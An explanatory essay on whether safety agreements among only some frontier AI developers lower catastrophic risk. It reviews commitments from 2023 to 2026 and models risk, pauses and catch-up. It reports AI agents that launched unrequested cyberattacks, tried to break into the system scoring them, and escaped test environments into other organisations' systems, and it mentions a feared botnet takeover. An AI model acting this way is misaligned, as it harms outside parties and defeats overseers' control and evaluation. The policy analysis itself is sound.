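# Do safety agreements among only some AI developers reduce risk?

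## What partial agreements exist and who is outside them

A small number of companies train the world's most capable AI models, and since 2023 groups of them have repeatedly promised to do so safely. Most of these promises concern testing, security and outside checks. In September 2026 the heads of several companies also called for slower development. No agreement so far has included every company whose models could do serious harm, and most leading Chinese developers have signed none. Researchers, officials and the companies themselves disagree about whether partial agreements make a catastrophe less likely, such as humans losing control of AI systems or an attacker using a model to build a biological weapon.

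A frontier developer is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest capability reached so far. A partial coalition is a group of frontier developers that make a common safety commitment when at least one important developer does not. An outsider, or holdout, is a developer that could affect the risk but has not made the coalition's commitment.

Companies make two kinds of commitments. Practice commitments cover how a company builds and checks its models, for example through testing, security or outside audits, but don't limit how fast it develops them. Pace commitments are promises to develop more slowly, by pausing, capping the computing power used for research, or waiting before putting a new model into use.

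Agreements about safety practices should be judged separately from agreements about pace, because outsiders can undo the benefits of a slowdown far more easily. A developer that hires auditors spends money and staff time, and if the audits work, its own models become safer whatever its rivals do. A developer that waits three months gives up three months of its lead, and the world gains that time only if nobody outside the coalition uses it to catch up. The two kinds can overlap. A promise to hold back any model that fails a safety test concerns only practice until a model fails, when it starts to affect pace by delaying a release.

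### The commitments of 2023 and 2024

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, published an open letter asking all developers to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. No frontier developer paused. On 21 July 2023 the Biden administration announced voluntary commitments from seven companies: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. They promised to have internal and external testers probe their models for dangerous behaviour before release, to protect the model weights (the learned numbers that make up a model) against theft, to share information about risks, to publicly report their models' capabilities and limits, and to develop marks that identify AI-generated material. The companies intended to keep these promises until regulation covering the same issues came into force.

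Eight more companies joined the White House accord in September 2023. The Verge, in *More companies commit to the White House AI safety accord*, listed them as Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI, and described many of their commitments as similar to the earlier ones. That brought the total to fifteen, but few of the eight were training models near the frontier, so coverage of the risk grew less than the number of signatories. xAI, which Elon Musk had announced that July, had not joined, and neither had Mistral AI in France or any Chinese developer.

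A wider agreement followed at the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, where sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. They included xAI, Mistral AI, Samsung and Naver from South Korea, two organisations from the United Arab Emirates, and the Chinese developer Zhipu AI. Four more companies signed later, including MiniMax and 01.AI from China. Each signatory promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. The framework had to define thresholds beyond which a severe risk would be intolerable and explain how the company would keep its models below them. If a company could not keep a model below the thresholds, it was not to develop or deploy that model.

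That last clause is the strongest promise in the series, at least on paper, because it commits a company to stop. Its weakness is that each company sets its own thresholds and judges for itself whether a model has crossed them. Around the time of the Paris summit, Anthropic welcomed the commitments from "over 16" frontier companies but asked governments to enforce the transparency of the resulting plans, which suggests that even a signatory that supported the commitments did not think they were enough. If companies do not keep such pledges, the pledges may give the public false reassurance.

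A coalition can also become less complete without any member leaving, and this happened quickly. Inflection, one of the original seven, had lost its founders and most of its staff to Microsoft by the spring of 2024. In January 2025 DeepSeek, a Chinese developer that had signed nothing in Seoul, drew worldwide attention with a model that came close to the best American ones.

### The summer of 2026

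For two years after the Seoul summit, the leading companies made no joint promise about speed. Some of the pressure for one came from staff of AI developers, who published a statement entitled "Pacing the Frontier" in July 2026. Pacing means deliberately developing AI capabilities below the maximum speed so that safety work can keep up, and does not require a halt. The statement did not bind the staff's employers, so it was not an agreement among developers in the sense defined above. Its main contribution was the phrase in its title, which the head of one of those developers adopted two months later.

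A series of security incidents occurred between the two. The most serious involved OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for download. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, describes how a swarm of AI agents (models that carry out long tasks by themselves) launched cyberattacks that nobody had asked for, on targets unrelated to their task. Individual agents sacrificed themselves for the success of the group. The swarm also tried to break into the system that was scoring its performance.

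Nobody was hurt and the economic damage was minimal, but the combination of this behaviour and the speed of progress alarmed Amodei. He worried that within six to twelve months, a more capable swarm with the same tendencies could take over the entire internet with a persistent botnet, a network of hijacked computers, possibly costing hundreds of billions of dollars. This is the forecast of one person who is well informed but has a stake in the subject, and the incident is not evidence for his timeline. It does show that agents from a leading developer attacked outside systems without being instructed to.

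Other developers had incidents too. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, counts four cases in which Anthropic's Claude models reached the internet from a test environment and entered other organisations' systems without authorisation, and notes that Meta had disclosed a testing incident of its own. But the Hugging Face attack had the largest political effect. According to Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, it set off that autumn's safety push, and a class action against OpenAI followed. Duball also relays a *New York Times* report that OpenAI staff had raised concerns about model security months earlier and that the company had ignored them. If that report is correct, OpenAI overlooked the kind of warning that internal checks are meant to address, even though it had signed both the 2023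 and the Seoul commitments.

### Amodei's plan and its endorsements

Amodei published the essay on 12 September 2026. In it he explains that he saw little sense in a pause in 2023 because the models of that time could not act coherently in the world or deceive anyone to a significant degree, so researchers would have had little to study in the time gained. He changed his mind because of the Hugging Face incident and recursive self-improvement, the use of AI models to build more capable AI models. Each round of this can speed up the next, and by his account it had made progress drastically faster since roughly the summer of 2026. He now believes that an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk, provided that developers spend it on alignment, which means making models do what their developers intend.

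Amodei's plan has three steps, which need not happen in order. First, every frontier developer gives embedded evaluators, who are independent assessors working inside the company, nearly the same access as employees. The evaluators verify that the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess the training process as well as the finished model. Amodei compares them to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks. Second, frontier developers in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Competitors would be agreeing to hold back their products, and he concedes that parts of this step are legally difficult and will need government support. Third, democratic and authoritarian governments coordinate as far as possible, and only where each side can verify what the other does.

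On the day the essay was published, the only commitment was Anthropic's, to the embedded evaluators. The measures on speed were all proposals. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) describes the responses that day, which make this distinction easy to miss. An hour after the essay appeared, Musk quoted it and wrote, "Dario is right." At half past twelve, Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, agreed that "we need to pace the frontier". In the evening, Demis Hassabis, the co-founder and chair of Google DeepMind, called the direction correct but said the details needed working through.

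Musk's support was a surprise because he had not joined the industry's earlier calls for a slowdown, although he had signed the open letter of March 2023. Berkowitz does not mention the heads of Meta, Microsoft or Nvidia in an account of the day, and saw no comparable change of mind in China. Amodei wrote that democracies can slow down only as much as American companies' lead over Chinese ones allows.

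The four men agreed on a direction, but none of them named a rate of progress, a starting date or a body to check compliance. David Sacks, a former Trump official who opposes the idea, noticed the gap at once and challenged OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. If they did not, he wrote, their proposal was a bid for "regulatory capture", meaning rules that suit the regulated companies. His claim about their motive is speculation, but the test was fair. A company that believes in pacing AI development can start with its own, unless it also believes that slowing down alone achieves nothing. In that case, its endorsement is an offer to slow down if the others do.

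### The White House Accord

Seventeen days later, on 29 September 2026, Donald Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, whose formal title is "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". Sundar Pichai signed for Google, Amodei for Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Musk for xAI and Jensen Huang for Nvidia. The document is short, a page of text and a page of signatures. webindia123, in *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026), reproduced its central passages. Companies that train and deploy frontier models are to set up four layers of controls and audits:

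1. Internal controls monitor each model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, especially in cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats. They also have to ensure that models do not hack or enter technical systems in unintended ways.
2. An internal team makes sure that these controls work as intended and that the company fixes any faults.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses the same thing from outside.
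4. An independent committee of the board of directors receives reports from the teams that run the controls and from the internal and external auditors, and ensures that the company deals with what they find.

The clause about hacking clearly reflects the summer's incidents. The rest resembles how large companies already organise financial auditing, and it has the same limitation. An auditor who asks whether controls operate as intended is checking a company against its own intentions, so a developer with weak controls that run as designed could pass. The signatories did agree to meet regularly and to write updated standards and best practices, so a common standard may come later. For now, the text makes each company "responsible for developing its own technology safely", and none of the four layers sets a level of danger at which a company must stop, which the Seoul commitments did at least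 in principle.

The Accord carries no penalties. Trump called it "morally binding", and Duball reports that nobody announced a mechanism to enforce it. When reporters asked about misuse of the models, Trump listed the Department of Justice, the FBI and the CIA as the agencies that would respond. Duball points out that he left out the Federal Trade Commission, which can pursue American companies for deceiving consumers with false promises. On legislation, the signatories wrote only that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations", and that they would carry out the steps in any case.

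The document the six companies signed contains only commitments on practices and none on speed, although four of the companies had a leader who had endorsed pacing earlier that month. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and *police yourselves*." Amodei told reporters that the pact was only "a start", and Zuckerberg used the same words, while Sacks treated it as a finished achievement. Both readings fit the text, since it neither rules out a slowdown nor brings one closer.

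Counting six signatories also overstates the coverage. Nvidia mainly makes the chips on which most developers train their models, and it competes little with the other five. Its signature could still have mattered, because it supplies both coalition members and outsiders and so has some influence over how fast outsiders can move. But the four layers concern the training and deployment of models and do not cover chip sales. Microsoft and Amazon, which had signed in 2023 and in Seoul, were not among the signatories, nor was any company from outside the United States.

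### After the Accord

Six weeks later, some of the missing companies joined a different coalition, the Paris Call for AI safety and security, which six governments and ten companies signed on 9 November 2026. The governments were those of Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists the companies as Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI, Sakana AI and Synthesia. Google, Meta, xAI, Nvidia and all Chinese developers were absent from this first list, which remained open to new signatories.

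The Paris text goes further than the Accord in one respect. Its signatories promise to comply strictly with safety standards that competent national authorities establish or recognise, under those authorities' oversight and with independent third-party evaluation. They also agree to publish non-sensitive evaluation results in a standard format. The promise's value depends on those standards, however, and neither the United States nor China, where most frontier developers have their headquarters, signed. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the companies also promised shutdown mechanisms and that CeSIA, a French AI safety group, thinks the declaration lacks enforcement power.

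The table shows which of the better-known companies signed each of the four joint documents.

| Company | White House, 2023 | Seoul, 2024 | Accord, September 2026 | Paris Call, 9 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| OpenAI | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Google | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Meta | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Nvidia | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Microsoft | yes | yes | no | yes |
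| Amazon | yes | yes | no | no |
| xAI | no | yes | yes | no |
| Mistral AI | no | yes | no | yes |
| Zhipu AI | no | yes | no | no |
| DeepSeek | no | no | no | no |
| Alibaba | no | no | no | no |

Only Anthropic and OpenAI signed all four. Apart from the Seoul clause about stopping, none of the documents addresses speed. The closest thing to a pace commitment since then is another proposal. Amodei's November 2026 essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, outlined legislation that would include speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement. He reported that Anthropic had begun working with embedded evaluators and had taken first steps towards following the rest of the framework voluntarily. Practice commitments have a record of more than three years, but frontier developers have not yet slowed down jointly, so any judgement about a joint slowdown has to rest on models, experiments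 and comparisons with other fields.

### What counts as lowering the risk

An agreement reduces the world's risk if it makes a catastrophe less likely. The total risk may still rise if the agreement makes members' models safer but also makes an outsider's reckless model more likely to arrive first.

It is harder to know what would have happened without an agreement. Sometimes the companies would have done the same thing anyway. Anthropic published its first safety framework in September 2023, eight months before companies agreed to publish one in the Seoul commitments, so any benefit from that part of the commitments must have come through other signatories. Where an agreement does change behaviour, the alternative may have been no agreement, a universal agreement some years later, or a law. An agreement can be better than no agreement but worse than a law, particularly if it made the law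 less likely.

A partial agreement can raise or lower the overall risk depending on how it affects the chance of a law that binds everyone. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that the chance of catastrophe is 10 per cent with no agreement, 9 per cent with a partial one and 5 per cent under such a law, and that without the agreement the law has a 40 per cent chance of passing. The overall risk without the agreement is 0.4 × 5 + 0.6 × 10 = 8 per cent. If the agreement reduces pressure on legislators and halves the chance of a law to 20 per cent, the risk rises to 0.2 × 5 + 0.8 × 9 = 8.2 per cent, even though the agreement made the companies that signed it more careful. If it makes legislation easier to pass and raises the chance to 50 per cent, the risk falls to 7 per cent. With these figures, the agreement reduces risk as long as the chance of a law stays above 25 per cent. Most of the disagreement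 about partial coalitions is about such side effects on legislators and outsiders, more than about the direct benefit of an audit or a test.

Supporters of partial agreements make three arguments. First, if the most advanced developers slow down together, the most dangerous systems arrive later and safety researchers have more time. Second, practices that a few companies adopt voluntarily can become industry custom, which legislators then write into law. Third, a developer that adopts a costly safety practice and stays competitive shows rivals and regulators that the practice is feasible.

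Critics argue that partial agreements can increase risk in three ways. First, careful developers who hold back give an advantage to less careful developers outside the agreement. Second, a signed pledge can delay binding rules by persuading the public and legislators that the companies have the danger under control when they do not. Third, membership in a safety agreement can make racing seem respectable, so that people who would have opposed the race, or refused to work on it, take part.

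## How the benefit depends on who joins

The harm one developer can do by staying out depends on how the risks from different developers combine. If each company has its own chance of causing a catastrophe, every company that becomes more careful lowers the total risk. But if an attacker needs only one model, guarding three companies' models well may protect no one if a fourth company's is poorly guarded.

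Economists faced the same problem with public goods, benefits that people enjoy whether or not they pay for them. They usually assumed that the amount available is the sum of everyone's contributions. Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, described two other possibilities. Under the weakest-link rule, the smallest contribution sets the amount, as when each person maintains one link of a chain. Under the best-shot rule, the largest contribution sets it, as when the whole community needs a single prize that any member might win.

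Scott Barrett's chapter in the International Task Force on Global Public Goods' *Cross-Cutting Issues* (2006) explains how the number of countries that must take part depends on the problem. The benefit of cutting greenhouse gases depends on the sum of all countries' cuts. A tonne avoided helps equally whichever country avoids it, so a group of willing countries can make some progress. Eradicating a disease is a weakest-link problem, because the whole effort fails if one country fails to eliminate it. Developing the polio vaccines was a best-shot case, because research in one country was enough for the whole world.

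Safety from an AI catastrophe is also a public good, and the same distinctions apply, except that a frontier rule replaces best shot. Under an adding-up rule, each developer adds its own risk, so the total grows with the number of developers. Under a weakest-link rule, the least careful developer determines the total risk. Under a frontier rule, the most advanced system determines it, because weaker systems could not cause a catastrophe however badly their makers behaved. As with best shot, one developer's conduct can be enough, but that developer is the one with the most capable system, which may not be the one that tries hardest to be safe.

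### An example with four developers

In a hypothetical example, four developers each have an independent 3 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe in a given year. The probability that none of them does is 0.97⁴, or about 88.5 per cent, so the total risk is about 11.5 per cent.

Three of the developers now agree on safety measures that cut each one's chance to 1 per cent, while the fourth stays out and changes nothing. The probability of getting through the year rises to 0.99³ × 0.97, or 94.1 per cent, and the total risk falls to about 5.9 per cent, roughly half what it was before the agreement.

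The outsider would cancel this gain only if its own chance, r, nearly tripled, from 3 per cent to about 8.8 per cent. At that level, 0.99³ × (1 − r) = 0.97⁴ and the total returns to 11.5 per cent. Whether other companies' restraint could raise the outsider's risk that much depends on how rivals choose their speed.

New developers can also cancel the gain. If a fifth developer starts up outside the agreement with a 3 per cent chance of its own, the total rises from 5.9 to 8.7 per cent, and a sixth brings it to 11.4 per cent, almost exactly the original level. The agreement would still help, because with six developers and no agreement the total would be 16.7 per cent. These figures assume that each newcomer adds danger. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026), an economic model of competing developers, uses that assumption and also an alternative in which the industry's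 danger at a given pace is fixed and divided among the companies, however many there are.

The result is much worse under the weakest-link rule, where one attacker makes a single attempt using whichever developer's model offers the best chance of success. With all four developers at 3 per cent, the total risk is 3 per cent. If three of them improve to 1 per cent, the attacker uses the fourth, and the total is still 3 per cent. It falls to 1 per cent only when the fourth developer joins too. If the agreement instead leads that developer to slip to 4 per cent, the total rises to 4 per cent, because the other three developers' improvements do nothing to offset the increase.

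Under the frontier rule, the benefit depends on whether the leader joins, not on how many developers do. If the leader joins, the total risk falls from 3 to 1 per cent even if the other three refuse. An outsider that trails the leader adds nothing to the total until it overtakes, whether its own risk is 8.8 per cent or 50. Even if nobody knows who will lead next year, the agreement lowers the expected risk as long as an outsider that would carry an 8.8 per cent risk has less than about a 26 per cent chance of leading. At that chance, the expected risk is 0.74 × 1 + 0.26 × 8.8, or roughly the 3 per cent expected without an agreement.

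The table gives the total yearly risk, in per cent, as developers join one by one and the rest stay at 3 per cent.

| Developers that have joined | Adding-up rule | Weakest-link rule | Frontier rule, leader joins first | Frontier rule, leader joins last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 11.5 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 1 | 9.6 | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| 2 | 7.8 | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| 3 | 5.9 | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| 4 | 3.9 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

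The adding-up column depends heavily on the four risks being independent, and they may well overlap. Developers hire from the same pool of researchers and use similar training methods, so one hidden flaw could be present in all four models. In the extreme case, any failure that affected a careful developer would also affect the careless ones. The chance of at least one catastrophe would then be the largest of the four individual chances, which is the weakest-link rule. Depending on the overlap, the total risk is between 3 and 11.5 per cent before the agreement and between 3 and 5.9 per cent after it.

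The rule also affects who wants to join. When safety depends on the weakest link, a careless developer cannot rely on others' care, because its own carelessness sets the risk it faces. Hirshleifer therefore expected people to undersupply weakest-link goods less than ordinary public goods, and best-shot goods more. *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods* (Harrison and Hirshleifer, 1989) describes laboratory experiments that strongly confirmed this pattern of free riding.

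That is mildly encouraging, since it gives a holdout the most reason to join where its absence does the most damage. But Varian applies the same rules to computer security in *System Reliability and Free Riding*, and shows that in a weakest-link case, effort settles at the level preferred by the party with the lowest ratio of benefit to cost. A developer that doubts the danger, or expects to earn a great deal by moving fast, would stay careless even if it understood the arithmetic.

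### Which rule fits which danger

No single rule covers every kind of catastrophe. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, warn against combining misuse, organisational failure and misalignment in one equation, because these need not share causes or safeguards. But *Against racing to AGI* (2025) points out that several independent catastrophic risks make it more likely that AI development causes some catastrophe. So risks can add up across kinds of danger even where they do not add up across developers.

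Misuse of a released model fits the weakest-link rule best, because someone who wants help with a biological weapon can try several models and use the one that refuses least. Barrett puts defence against bioterrorism in the same class, because a pathogen released in one country would threaten all the others. The frontier rule also applies to some extent, because the attacker needs a sufficiently capable model. When a dangerous ability first appears, perhaps only the leader's model has it, and the risk then depends on the leader's safeguards until someone else releases a comparable model. A patient group will find the model with the weakest safeguards, but an impulsive person will probably use whichever chatbot is already on their phone, so the risks from impulsive attackers add up across developers.

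Economists who model loss of control disagree about how to combine the risks from different developers. Gan adds up the developers' hazards. A hazard is the chance of a catastrophe per unit of time, given that none has happened yet. (A hazard of 1 per cent a month gives a probability of about 11 per cent over a year.) In Gan's model, each developer advances its own frontier, and a catastrophe at any one of them destroys what all of them have at stake. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), by Fudenberg and Koh, instead uses the frontier rule. In its model of two firms, the hazard depends on how far the more capable firm has got beyond a threshold that rises as safety research progresses. *Racing to Ruin* (2026) also derives one common hazard from the frontier. Under the frontier rule, a trailing firm adds no danger until it catches up.

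The choice between adding up developers' risks and using the frontier rule depends on whether a system somewhat behind the leader's could already escape human control. If several developers pass the dangerous level within a few months of one another, each adds its own chance of failure, so adding up the risks is more accurate. The frontier rule would be right if the world adapts quickly, for instance because the leader's AI can help contain weaker systems. Nobody has good evidence on this yet.

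The MIRI Technical Governance Team, a group at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute that wants to halt the development of superintelligence, warns that a single incautious project outside an agreement could "nullify the caution" of everyone inside. This sounds like a weakest-link argument, though one developer is enough to cause the catastrophe under all of these rules. The members' caution looks nearly worthless to the team because it believes that superintelligence built with present methods would lead to human extinction. If the outsider in the example had a 95 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe, cutting each member's chance from 3 to 1 per cent would lower the total only from 95.4 to 95.1 per cent, even with the risks adding up. Someone who puts the outsider's chance at 3 per cent can accept the same logic and still think the partial agreement very worthwhile.

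Theft of model weights combines the frontier and weakest-link rules. A thief usually wants the most capable model, so the leader's security matters most. When several developers have models of similar quality, the thief can choose among them, and the least secure developer sets the risk. A government trying to catch up will go after the best model, but a criminal gang may settle for an older one that is easier to reach. If several groups work separately, the risks add up. An outsider that publishes its weights has nothing left to steal, so its security hardly matters here, although its models can still be misused.

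Accidents in internal testing are the clearest case in which the benefit adds up as each company joins. Every company that runs powerful agents in a test environment has its own chance of letting one escape, and better containment at one company lowers that chance whatever the others do. The incidents of 2026 are consistent with this, since OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta each had a separate one. None came near a catastrophe, though, and a defender of the frontier rule could reply that only a test of the most capable system could cause one. The companies' risks would also overlap if they relied on the same faulty containment software.

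### How much participation each agreement needs

If different dangers call for different rules, they also call for different numbers of participants. *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues, 2025) argues that an international agreement may waste time if companies can carry out the measure alone, and that it is a mistake to concentrate on individual firms when a measure needs coordination. Of the agreements developers might make, sharing safety research needs the fewest participants, followed by incident reports, security, testing before release, a cap on research speed, and a full pause, which needs the most.

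Shared safety research comes closest to a best-shot good. Blomquist and colleagues give the example of a breakthrough in formal verification, which means proving mathematically that a system meets its specification. One team could find it and everyone could use it, including developers outside the agreement. In an illustrative scenario from Gan's model, a year of safety research at the normal rate cuts the hazard at every later level of capability to about 36 per cent of what it would have been. If all four developers in the example could apply such findings, each one's risk would fall from 3 to about 1.1 per cent, and the total risk from 11.5 to about 4 per cent.

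The research helps only if the outsider uses it, and some of it is risky to publish. Blomquist and colleagues describe a "safety-capability paradox", in which understanding how a model works helps people both supervise it and build a more powerful one. They consider testing protocols, monitoring tools and shutdown mechanisms fairly easy to separate from capabilities. Technical alignment research and methods for supervising very capable models are harder to separate, so a coalition that shares only the research that is safe to publish may withhold some of what the outsider most needs.

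Incident reporting also helps when only a few developers take part. If one company reports how its agents got out of a test environment, everyone who runs similar agents can learn from it, and each additional company that reports gives the others more to learn from. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) calls for such reporting infrastructure so that policymakers can help researchers understand shared risks. However, a partial scheme misses accidents at developers that haven't joined, and those may be the worst ones.

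Companies have mixed motives for taking part. According to *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025), an "AI Three Mile Island", named after the American nuclear accident of 1979, could devastate the entire sector. That risk gives each company a reason to help rivals avoid accidents, but also a reason to keep quiet about its own. In *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, Mengesha (2026) proposes supplementing reports with a public registry where developers, cloud providers and government agencies file their plans for specified emergencies in advance. Mengesha would judge such a scheme by whether it improves on the present lack of coordination, and a partial coalition can pass that test.

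Security agreements have to include every developer whose model is worth stealing, but they can leave out those far behind. Getting all the necessary developers to join is hard. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts, describes securing model weights as a collective-action problem, because it puts the developer at a competitive disadvantage while society at large gets the benefit. A developer may also lack the means to secure its models, in which case the others can help it even if it hasn't signed. Barrett recounts that some poor countries could not have eliminated smallpox without help. The eradication programme cost about $100 million beyond ordinary disease control and saved the world roughly $1.35 billion a year, yet it nearly failed for lack of money. A rival gives up less by sharing security tools than by sharing research, because the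 tools do little to strengthen the outsider's models.

Testing before release needs somewhat wider membership. Where risks add up, testing helps regardless of what outsiders do, but it works much less well against misuse, because one developer that releases a comparable model without testing gives attackers an alternative. Companies can also make their own standards depend on those of outsiders. Mengesha notes that Anthropic's approach allows it to lower required safeguards if another developer passes a capability threshold without them. This protects Anthropic from competing at a disadvantage, but if all members had such a clause and used it fully, the least careful developer would set the standard for everybody, even where risks would otherwise add up.

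A cap on research speed has to bind every developer that could take the lead while the cap lasts, since outsiders can use the time to catch up. Gan finds that restraint by one developer achieves much less than a common rule, and that a voluntary pledge on speed achieves little unless it binds every lab. The frontier rule relaxes this requirement slightly, because developers years behind the leader can stay out of a short cap without doing much harm. The size of the lead determines which developers can stay out, and theft or publication of the leader's methods can shrink that lead quickly.

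A full pause needs the broadest membership, because the longer it lasts, the more time outsiders have to reach the dangerous level. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes such a halt and treats the race as a collective-action problem among developers that may themselves fear the result. The MIRI Technical Governance Team, which supports the proposal, accepts that a pause without global coverage cannot remove the risk completely, but thinks a partial coalition could make one work by controlling the supply of chips. US companies, mainly Nvidia, design most advanced AI chips, TSMC in Taiwan makes almost all of them, and the Dutch firm ASML builds the machines that print their smallest features. A coalition that controlled these companies could deny outsiders the computing power to train frontier models, watch for secret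 projects and, as a last resort, sabotage them.

The team's plan therefore requires the cooperation of a few governments rather than the consent of every developer. That cooperation may be easier to get, but it is very different from a pledge among companies. Better algorithms could also eventually let outsiders manage with fewer chips. The plan relies on the United States and China joining early, so even this partial coalition would have to include the two countries that are racing each other.

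## How much delay a partial slowdown can buy

A coalition that cannot control outsiders' chips can still delay the most dangerous systems, but only by as much as its lead over outsiders. Suppose its best developer would build a certain system in month 12 and the most advanced outsider would build it in month 18, giving the coalition a six-month lead. If the coalition pauses while outsiders continue at the same speed, only the coalition's date moves back. The system first exists on the earlier of the two dates, so the delay equals the length of the pause or the lead, whichever is shorter.

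| Length of pause | Coalition finishes | Outsider finishes | Delay to the world's first such system |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | month 12 | month 18 | none |
| 3 months | month 15 | month 18 | 3 months |
| 6 months | month 18 | month 18 | 6 months |
| 12 months | month 24 | month 18 | 6 months |

The second half of the year-long pause does not delay the first dangerous system any further, and it leaves the outsider six months ahead. The coalition's safety researchers still get the full year, but the first dangerous system then comes from a developer that may ignore their findings.

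A partial slowdown has the same limit as a pause. At half speed, the coalition loses half a month of its lead every month, so an outsider six months behind catches up after a year. The delay builds up gradually. A system that was two months' work away arrives two months late, and only systems at least six months' work away arrive the full six months late. A pause delays every later system by the same amount, so it is the better choice if the danger is close.

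The size of the lead depends on which developers have joined. Suppose developer A is three weeks ahead of B, two months ahead of C and seven months ahead of D. If A pauses alone, B takes its place within three weeks. If A and B pause together, they can delay the frontier by two months, and if C joins them, by seven. C's joining adds five months even though C is only third. But if A and C agree without B, they can still delay the frontier by at most three weeks, and B and C can't delay it at all without A.

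David Sacks challenged OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for anyone else. The best reply is that a company only weeks ahead of its closest rival can use up its whole lead and still delay AI progress by less than a month, while several companies that slow down together may delay it much longer.

### Outsiders who depend on the leaders

Assuming that outsiders keep their speed can be too pessimistic. Some outsiders learn from the leaders by distillation (training a model on a stronger model's answers) or by stealing methods and model weights. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) argues that a slowdown in the United States would therefore slow Chinese companies too, because they would have weaker models to distil and worse algorithms to steal. If outsiders only copied, they could never overtake the leaders, and a pause would delay the frontier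 by the full length of the pause.

Real outsiders probably fall somewhere in between. The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group that published that proposal, estimates that the leading country is four to eight months ahead of its closest rival. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) reports that the group also thinks the rival would need about a year to catch up if the leader halted. At the middle of that range, a six-month lead would allow a pause of about a year, which implies that the rival would move at about half its usual speed once the leader stopped.

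Copying can also wipe out the lead. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, calls the American lead "functionally illusory" if a rival can take most of it overnight by stealing weights or algorithmic secrets. Security, though a practice commitment, protects the time a pace commitment is supposed to gain.

All this leaves aside outsiders who change their speed on purpose when they see the leaders stop.

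### Catching up after a pause

Chips keep arriving while research is paused, so a developer that starts work again has more computing power than before and can make up some of the lost time. Gan's paper calculates how much a single lab could make up. In the calculation, a lab working at full speed takes 18 months to get from AI that can fully automate software engineering to top-expert-dominating AI, which is better than the best human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The lab's computing power doubles every six months, and its research speed grows with the square root of the computing power it uses, so in a year its computing power quadruples and its research speed doubles.

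If the lab pauses for 12 months at the start, it resumes at twice its original speed. The work that would have taken 18 months now takes about 11, and the lab finishes in month 23.2. A pause of a year has delayed the final system by only 5.2 months. For a pause of p months and a full-speed period of T months, the delay at the end is

D = (1/γ) × ln[1 + (e^(γp) − 1) × e^(−γT)],

where γ is the monthly growth rate of research speed, here about 0.058. With these numbers e^(γp) is 2 and e^(γT) is 2.83, which gives 5.2 months. The lab's own AI models also speed up its research, tenfold by the end, but at any given level of capability they help equally with or without the pause, so they drop out of the comparison.

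However, the first advance after the pause still comes 12 months late, and the delay shrinks only as the lab catches up. Gan does not model a rival, but if one follows the same path six months behind without pausing, it takes the lead in month 6 and keeps it until about month 21, when the pausing lab overtakes it. The lab finishes in month 23.2 and the rival in month 24. Catching up therefore shortens the six-month delay in the simple case by less than a month, and the coalition still builds the final system first, though it has to accept being behind for more than a year.

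After a pause, a developer can choose not to catch up. In Gan's scenario, a lab that has waited a year can repeat its original path at its original pace by giving capability research one eighth of its computing power instead of half. This preserves the full 12-month delay and frees many chips for safety work, but an outsider that was six months behind would finish first. If the lab instead resumes without any limit, it loses more than half of the delay but protects its lead better.

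How fully developers would catch up is uncertain. AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* contrasts a lab that returns to the curve it would have followed with one that only resumes its old rate of progress, and places the truth somewhere between the two. Gan's result also falls between them, but it assumes that computing power grows whatever the lab does. A company that sells no new models for a year may earn less and buy fewer chips. If growth in computing power also slows, the effect may last longer. In the simple model of *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025), halving the growth rate of computing power also halves the growth rate of the length of tasks that AI can complete. The model's assumptions exclude the case that most worries supporters of pacing, in which AI rapidly improves itself through better software alone.

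A developer with many more chips than its rival can also catch up after falling behind. Parrack estimates that a leading American lab has about 3.5 times the computing power of a Chinese counterpart and could therefore do research about 1.9 times as fast at equal capability, which is close to what Gan's square-root rule gives. At that rate, an American lab that fell six months behind would catch up in less than seven months.

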